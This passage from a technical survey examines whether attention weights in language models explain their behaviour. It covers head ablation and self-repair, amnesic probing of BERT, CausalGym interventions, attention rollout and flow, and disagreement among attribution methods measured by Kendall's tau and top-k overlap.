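Other results are less favourable. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for Italian sentences, removing components sensitive to hierarchical grammar had much the same effect as removing random ones. Attention may also matter less than the feedforward blocks, which alignment scores leave out. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) found that, when individual components were switched off during syntactic transformations, the feedforward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and the attention heads for 35%.

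### Compensation and collateral damage

A head can matter even if removing it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect head by head in Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model, on a million tokens of text. For many heads, especially those in later layers, the parts of the model after the removed head made up for some of the loss, but rarely all of it.

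The importance of a single attention head is hard to define because other heads can compensate when it is removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) notes that two components with the same job can each look unimportant until both are removed. Redundant adjectives cause the same problem for leave-one-out, which removes one input word at a time.

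Removing a head can also exaggerate its importance. Setting its output to zero may give later layers a combination of values that never occurs in normal use. Some researchers therefore replace the output with its average over many texts, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that a head is vestigial. It may have been useful early in training and since lost its purpose, while other parts of the network still cancel out its signal. Removing the head would then lower performance because those parts would be correcting for a signal that is no longer there, even though the head did not help the finished model.

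### Erasing a property from the vectors

Amnesic probing removes information instead of components. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors. They then removed from each vector whatever the classifier had relied on. For a property with two values, one removal step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

where $h$ is the vector and $w$ the classifier's weights. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which contains nothing that this classifier can use. They then trained another classifier on the new vectors and repeated the process until a classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the vectors to BERT's output layer and checked whether it still predicted the right word.

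Any large change to the vectors may harm prediction, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The results below are for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy of probe (%) | Word accuracy before (%) | After erasing the property (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
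| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe can detect but the model does not use. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, though six is a very small sample.

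Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT on predicting masked words, the task it was trained for. Erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was mainly on grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". Errors like these are what one would expect if BERT used part of speech to decide what type of word belongs in the gap.

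The fall in accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1% for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it looks that BERT uses them. The erasure removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries, which would destroy most of each vector whichever directions were chosen. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed more than the labels.

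*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average of the vectors without that label to the average of those with it. LEACE also removes few directions, and provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property. The table gives the fall in word accuracy in percentage points, with the loss from random removal in brackets.

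| Method | Dependency label | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 85.4 (89.5) | 79.5 (89.3) | 21.2 (3.9) |
| Mean projection | 14.6 (0.1) | 28.7 (0.3) | 7.3 (0.1) |
| LEACE | 7.3 (0.4) | 23.2 (0.1) | 3.9 (0.2) |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than erasing dependency labels or the 45 tags, so the method could not show that BERT uses either. The gentler methods show that BERT uses both, but that most of the original damage was unrelated to grammar. The size of the effect is uncertain, since erasing dependency labels with mean projection gives twice the loss that LEACE gives.

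Erasure can also remove too little, because all three methods target information that a linear classifier can detect, and a property may survive in a more complex form. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were still only 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

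Amnesic probing tests the vectors, not the attention patterns that alignment scores measure. Chen and colleagues intervened on those patterns directly. After finding that syntactic attention appears suddenly while BERT is learning, they retrained BERT with an extra term in its training loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, $D(x_i)$ contains the grammatical dependents of word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given dependent. The loss penalises attention between grammatically linked words when $\lambda$ is positive and rewards it when $\lambda$ is negative. If the largest weight between "fed" and "cats" is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.001, the pair adds 0.0008 to the loss.

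These are the results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

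A head removed after training might be vestigial, but that cannot explain why a model does worse when it never develops the pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. That seems too strong, because the score fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, when guessing would score 0.50, and they acknowledge that the model eventually learns to represent some of what it lost in other ways. The penalty also reduces all attention between linked words, including attention that serves other purposes. Suppression also made BERT worse at predicting words and at GLUE, so the harm was not confined to grammar.

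Closer alignment with grammar did not make models better. Rewarding syntactic attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and worsened every other measure. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training helped slightly, but the advantage faded as training continued. Among ordinary BERT models that differed only in their random starting points, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar.

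### CausalGym

Another way to intervene is to swap information between two grammatical sentences, which disturbs the model less than deleting it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 such tasks. In one of them the model reads "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", or "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". An interpretability method proposes a direction $a$ in the model's vectors that is supposed to represent singular and plural. The test replaces only the part of the first sentence's vector that lies along this direction with the corresponding part from the second:

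$$f^*(b, s) = f(b) + \big(f(s) \cdot a - f(b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

Here $f(b)$ and $f(s)$ are the vectors for the base sentence and the source sentence, and $a$ has length 1. If the model uses this direction, it should now prefer "are" after "author". The score is the logarithm of the change in odds:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p^*(\text{are})}{p^*(\text{is})}\right)$$

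where $p^*$ is a probability after the swap. Suppose the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, and after the swap gives them 0.2 and 0.4. The score is then log(6 × 2) = 2.48. A direction that the model ignores scores 0.

Arora and colleagues tested seven methods on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each layer they took the best word position, then averaged over layers. They also ran a control task in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang, with the correct answers replaced by arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give", and subtracted that score. The difference can exceed the original score because the control score can be negative. These are results for the largest model:

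| Method | Score | Score minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's score means that the swap typically multiplied the odds by about 30, so probes often find directions that the model uses. Linear discriminant analysis also looks for a direction that separates singular from plural, but swapping along that direction barely affected the output, so a direction that separates the two is not guaranteed to be one that the model uses.

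DAS has an unfair advantage because its direction is trained to produce the desired output. It could make the model output "dog" or "give" almost as readily as the correct verb, and it had effects even in models that had just been initialised. Its lead over other methods disappears once the control score is subtracted. So an intervention that changes behaviour does not necessarily reveal a mechanism that was already there. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark later applied causal tests of this kind to tasks beyond grammar.

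Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads in Pythia and Gemma 3 by replacing a head's whole output with its output from the other sentence in a pair. This requires no training, so it avoids the problem with DAS. In one type of pair, "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". Three heads in the middle layers of Pythia 1B had a large effect on the choice between ending the sentence and adding an object across seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses. Sentences about capital cities, with similar distances between the key words, produced a different pattern. Strengthening the components they identified also improved the model's grammatical judgements.

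This is much better evidence than any alignment score that a model uses an attention head for grammar, but it doesn't extend to all grammar. Kumon and Yanaka found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question.

### Redirecting attention in decoder models

If attention weights explain what a model does, changing them should change its behaviour in a predictable way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models. The average attention weight between two tokens falls steeply with distance. Dangal and Shakya proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay context between distant tokens. If so, increasing attention to them should help.

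They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of each such token before the softmax converted the scores into shares. With $\delta = 2$, this multiplies the token's exponentiated score by 7.4. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24% in relative terms but remained very small. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, for instance, it rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

The expected benefit did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant improvement in how well context carried over distance. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The 3-billion-parameter Llama worsened by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

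Dangal and Shakya's second argument does not hold up. The models read four invented facts and had to rank the right name above three others. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5%. Attention fell more steeply in Llama, so its lower score is what the fall in attention would predict, though Dangal and Shakya regard the result as the opposite. More surprisingly, both models did better as the distance grew, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

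The redirection experiment has limitations too. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions apart, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also applied the same change to every head in every layer. Extra attention to commas might help in one head and interfere in another, so the experiment can't rule out that attention matters in particular heads, such as the three that Kumon and Yanaka identified.

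## Does attention agree with other measures of importance?

Swapping, erasing or redirecting parts of a model takes effort, and the result depends on how the researcher does it. An easier check leaves the model unchanged. The researcher ranks the input words by attention weight and again by another measure of importance, such as gradients or leave-one-out, then calculates how well the two rankings agree. The reasoning is that if attention weights show which words mattered, the rankings should be roughly the same.

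The usual score is Kendall's tau, which compares the rankings one pair of words at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $C$ the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score 0 on average. Suppose attention ranks the words of "The acting here is superb" as superb, acting, here, is, The, while gradients rank them as superb, acting, The, is, here. Of the ten pairs of words, the rankings agree on seven and disagree on the three among "here", "is" and "The". Tau is therefore (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, even though both rankings have the same top two words in the same order.

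### Jain and Wallace's experiment

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran this test on text classification, question answering and entailment. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs, and none were transformers. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and the weighted sum goes to a classifier. Each text therefore has one set of weights, whereas BERT's base version has 144 grids of them.

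They compared the weights with two other measures. The first was the size of the gradient for each word, with the attention weights held at their original values. The second was leave-one-out, for which they measured the change in the output by total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |\hat{y}_{1c} - \hat{y}_{2c}|$$

The sum is over the possible labels $c$. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55, the probability of "negative" rises from 0.05 to 0.45, and the distance is (0.40 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.40.

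The table gives the average tau for each dataset, with a slash between the figures for different labels. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
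| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| World or business news | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
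| Questions about tiny stories (bAbI), one fact | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| bAbI, two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 0.31 / 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.58 / 0.57 |

Every average for the LSTM is below 0.5. Jain and Wallace also counted the texts in which the correlation was statistically significant, but that count mostly reflects text length. Attention and gradients correlated significantly in all of the diabetes records, which average 1,858 tokens. They did so in only about half of the film review sentences, which average 19 tokens, although tau was nearly as high.

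The simpler model scores much better, and part of the reason is arithmetic. When each word has its own vector $h_t$ and the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \; \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_\alpha} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

where $h_\alpha$ is the weighted sum. The attention weight is a factor of the gradient, so the two would correlate even if the weights were arbitrary. In an LSTM, changing one word also changes the vectors at other positions, and the gradient adds up effects that pass through all of them. A low tau could therefore mean that attention weights misrepresent what matters to the classifier, or only that a position in an LSTM no longer stands for a single word.

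Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance, and they said that nobody can say objectively how high the correlation should be. They also acknowledged that the arbitrary ordering of many unimportant words could lower tau. But they pointed out that, except on entailment, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average, although the same unimportant words were present. The paper separately tested whether very different attention weights can produce the same prediction.

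### Removing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deliberately used a lower standard that avoided the mismatch between positions and words. They tested only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain.

Their method sets some attention weights to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and runs the classifier again. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the largest and rescaling the others gives 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and the classifier would get an input unlike those it was trained on. They used four datasets of reviews and questions with five or ten possible labels. None of the models was a transformer. Some had one attention layer over all the words, while others had one over the words in each sentence and another over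 the sentences.

Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it changed the output less, the two weights were usually close in size, which supports attention as a measure of importance. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero, and in most texts removing the highest weight did not change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over a document, so that any of several sentences about sport is enough to classify a question as "sports".

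They then removed attention weights one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's decision changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. They compared the attention order with a random order and with an order based on the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but not fewer than the gradient order. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

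One possible reason is that attention weights have no sign, whereas gradients distinguish evidence for the decision from evidence against it. In a negative review that praises the music, the model may attend strongly to the praise, and removing it would strengthen the negative prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test defines importance by the winning label alone, and that high weights might mark inputs that push the model towards any label.

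The amount of mixing before the attention layer made a large difference. With a recurrent network, the decision often stayed the same until most of the attention weights had been removed. It changed much sooner when each vector contained only a word and its close neighbours, and sooner still with no mixing, where attention did about as well as the gradients or better. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) similarly reports that training an ordinary LSTM to keep its word vectors more distinct improved the correlation between attention and integrated gradients. Much of the negative evidence about attention from 2019 therefore comes from what recurrent networks do to the vectors before attention reaches them. Transformers also mix information between positions, and they do so in every layer.

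### Tasks that depend on attention

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) think that whether attention agrees with other measures of importance depends on the task. When a model classifies a single text, the weight of a word depends only on that word's vector and on parameters fixed in training. They compare this to a gate that lets more or less of each vector through, and argue that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. In entailment, question answering and translation, the weights also depend on a second text or on the translation so far.

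They tested this by replacing the learned weights with equal ones, both in training and in use, or by shuffling the learned weights of a finished model. These are results for recurrent models with one type of attention:

| Task | Normal score | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7% | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| News topics | 96.4% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
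| Entailment (SNLI) | 75.7% | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1% | −44.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 BLEU | −10.4 | −29.7 |

The design of the models explains much of this contrast. In the entailment model, only the weighted sum of the premise vectors goes to the classifier, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the classifier gets no information about the hypothesis, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that the model needs its attention weights, but not that the highest-weighted words are the reason for the answer. In the original model of Rocktäschel and colleagues, by contrast, a vector for the hypothesis reached the classifier directly.

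The task explanation also fits poorly with Jain and Wallace's correlations. If attention explained predictions only in tasks with two texts, tau should be higher in those tasks than in classification, but it was mostly lower. On the simplest bAbI task, Jain and Wallace's LSTM answered every question correctly, but the tau between attention and other measures was only 0.25 for gradients and 0.16 for leave-one-out. Shuffling the attention weights in Vashishth and colleagues' model for the same task reduced accuracy to 28.3%. A model can therefore need its attention weights even when their ranking of the words barely agrees with other rankings. In a story such as "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", few words matter for finding Sandra, so the order of the others can easily determine most of tau.

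Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, layer by layer. Performance fell substantially in all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. They expected this, because the weights in a transformer always depend on two tokens, the one attending and the one attended to. This limits how far the 2019 results for single texts apply to transformers, in either direction.

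### Rollout and flow

A transformer has no single set of attention weights to compare with other measures of importance. Averaging over heads still leaves one grid of weights per layer, and in the upper layers these weights apply to positions that already combine information from several words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input.

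Both start by adjusting for the fact that each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector. They count the old vector and the attention output as equal halves:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

where $W_{\text{att}}$ is the grid of attention weights, averaged over heads, and $I$ gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Attention rollout then multiplies the adjusted grids of successive layers:

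$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l \, \tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads "keys cabinet" and a special token whose final vector goes to the classifier. In layer 2, the classifier token has attention weights of 0.2 on "keys", 0.6 on "cabinet" and 0.2 on itself. After the adjustment, these become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The adjusted weights for both layers, with invented values, are:

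| Layer and token | to keys | to cabinet | to classifier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, keys | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 1, cabinet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Layer 1, classifier token | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, classifier token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Three routes lead from the classifier token back to "keys", one through each position in the middle. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products: 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.34. For "cabinet" the sum is 0.1 × 0.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24.

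Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the classifier token to each input word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three routes to "keys" carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The three routes to "cabinet" carry 0.0, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4. With more layers, routes can share a pipe, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

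| Measure | keys | cabinet | classifier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The attention weights in layer 2 are higher for "cabinet" than for "keys", but the vector at "cabinet" already contains much of the information from "keys", so rollout and flow both rank "keys" higher. Rollout values add up to 1, but flow values may not, because the calculation for each word can use the full capacity of every pipe.

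Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared each measure with a form of leave-one-out that replaces a word with a marker for unknown words. The table gives Spearman's correlation, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Like tau, it is a rank correlation from −1 to 1, but it is usually somewhat higher for the same rankings.

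| Layer | Attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow agree with erasure far better than raw attention weights do. But the first layer's raw weights score 0.69, almost as high as either method at its best. When the comparison is with gradients, first-layer attention scores 0.53, compared with 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow at the top layer. Much of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding the upper layers' raw attention weights, which researchers could also do by using layer 1.

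The result did not carry over well to a larger model. In DistilBERT, trained to classify film reviews, all three measures had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.14 with gradients on 100 sentences. Both methods also ignore the feedforward networks and the length of the value vectors. They therefore count 90% attention to a separator token as a 90% contribution, even when the token's value vector is close to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues had corrected this error for single layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore presents rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not as an exact history of the model's vectors.

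### Rollout in large decoders

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in a decoder, where every later token can attend to them. Attention sinks make this worse. The computation needed for flow also grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. *AtMan* (2023), which introduced a method of changing attention scores and measuring the effect on the output, left flow out of its tests of large language models for this reason.

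*AtMan* also raises a more basic objection, that rollout does not use the model's output probabilities. If a classifier gives "positive" 0.51 and "negative" 0.49, a gradient method can explain each label separately, but rollout produces the same ranking of input tokens for both. In a question-answering test, rollout found the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the method in *AtMan*.

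In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 350 questions whose answers appeared word for word in a passage, then checked how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens. A perfect ranking would score 1. Rollout scored 0.147, random numbers scored 0.113, and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with rules for transformers, scored 0.565. Their own method, which uses only attention weights, scored 0.601. It takes the strongest weight on each token in each layer, raises very small values so that one weak layer cannot reduce a token's score to almost zero, and multiplies the results across layers.

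These scores measure whether a method finds the answer people expect, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. However, they do show that attention weights contain information that rollout loses. Rollout blurs this information by summing over all routes, while another way of combining the same weights preserves it.

### When few methods agree

As the correlation test became popular, researchers began to cite higher agreement with gradients as evidence that a new kind of attention was more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the other methods agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard. They compared attention with five attribution methods in an LSTM and in DistilBERT, using 500 texts per dataset and three separately trained copies of each model. For DistilBERT, they used rollout to calculate the attention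 scores.

Besides LIME and integrated gradients, the methods included DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a neutral input. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives selected average tau values for film review sentences (SST-2) and entailment (SNLI).

| Pair of methods | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI |
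|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Attention is clearly the outlier for the LSTM on review sentences, as Jain and Wallace had found, but not for DistilBERT. Across all five datasets, only attribution methods with closely related calculations agreed moderately, and every other pair had a tau between 0.003 and 0.29. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, hardly agreed. Attention's tau with the attribution methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, so it agreed with them about as well as most of them agreed with each other.

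Anyone who rejects attention in DistilBERT because of its low correlation would have to reject nearly all the alternatives too. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They suggest that people instead judge whether explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. However, judging explanations by intuition would measure how plausible they are, not how faithful they are to the model.

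Krishna and colleagues named the wider phenomenon the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Neely and colleagues report that Krishna's team found it regularly frustrates people who work with machine learning and occurs with tables and images as well as text.

### What tau and top-k overlap reward

Some of this disagreement comes from the measure. Tau counts every pair of words equally, and in a longer text almost all pairs consist of unimportant words. A text of 19 words, the average length of Jain and Wallace's review sentences, has 171 pairs, and only 35 of them include either of the top two words. If two methods rank the same two words first and second and order the rest at random, tau will average 35 / 171, or 0.20, which is in the range of the values that made attention look unreliable.

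A high tau can also hide a serious disagreement. For example, one method might rank "superb" first of 19 words and another rank it last. If both rank the other 18 words in the same order, only the 18 pairs that include "superb" are in opposite orders, and tau is (153 − 18) / 171 = 0.79. Someone who looks only at the most important word would get a different explanation from each method.

In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, the heat maps of most methods highlighted the word "technically", and the maps looked alike at first glance, but the average tau between them was only 0.01.

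The obvious remedy is to compare only the $k$ highest-ranked words, since these are what a reader sees. The score is the share of them that both methods chose. For the two rankings of "The acting here is superb", it depends on $k$ as follows:

| $k$ | Chosen by both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 1.00 |
| 2 | superb, acting | 1.00 |
| 3 | superb, acting | 0.67 |
| 4 | superb, acting, is | 0.75 |
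| 5 | all five words | 1.00 |

As $k$ changes, the overlap falls and then rises, even though the rankings stay the same. Two random rankings of $n$ words share, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ words, which is 0.11 for two of 19 words and 0.53 for ten. An overlap of 0.5 is good evidence of agreement at $k = 2$ but no evidence at $k = 10$. Researchers have set $k$ to values from 1 to 10, or to a fixed percentage of the text's length, often without much justification.

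### Different words in the same phrase

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for a linguistic cause of disagreement between attribution methods. They applied six methods to a DistilBERT model trained on entailment and compared the four tokens each method ranked highest. In one 13-token sentence, no two methods chose the same four, and together they chose 12 of the 13 tokens. Yet most methods picked some part of both "are standing" and "are unloading".

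The methods differed systematically in which word of a phrase they picked. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that four methods had all highlighted. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, the gradient multiplied by the input picked "the" or another determiner. For three of the gradient-based methods, about 10% of the top tokens were punctuation, which can hardly indicate whether one sentence follows from another. Kamp and colleagues suspect that some methods find roughly the right place in the sentence but not the right word.

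They therefore compared whole phrases, counting a phrase as chosen if a method selected any token in it. They also replaced the fixed $k$ with a rule from their earlier work, which selects a token if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the text. Their agreement score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\text{number of tokens with } r(w) > 0}$$

where $r(w)$ is the share of methods that selected token $w$. With two methods, it runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. For the top three words in the example above, it is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

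Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement by applying the same flexible rule to each method's shuffled scores. These baselines averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the lead over chance was about 0.03 in both cases. The lead was larger, especially for phrases, over random choices of about four tokens or the equivalent number of phrases, which scored 0.54 and 0.57. But the flexible rule often selects more than four tokens, which makes agreement by chance more likely than in those random choices.

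It is well documented that different methods tend to highlight different words in the same phrase, but this probably explains less of the disagreement than one might infer from the scores of 0.61 and 0.69. Whether it matters depends on the task. A reader loses little if one method highlights "the" and another "ships", but highlighting "not" instead of "good" in "not good" gives a very different impression.

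### Shared errors and different measurements

Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness, by analogy with scientific findings that hold up when researchers obtain them in different ways. This reasoning holds only if the methods can fail independently. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau of 0.97 in the LSTM because one builds on the other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that either is faithful.

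Methods with different calculations can also make the same mistake. Leave-one-out and gradients can both score each adjective in "superb, wonderful acting" near zero, because removing or slightly changing one adjective makes little difference while the other is there. The two sets of scores would agree, but both would understate the adjectives' importance. If attention put 0.4 on each adjective, it would disagree with both methods and reflect that importance better.

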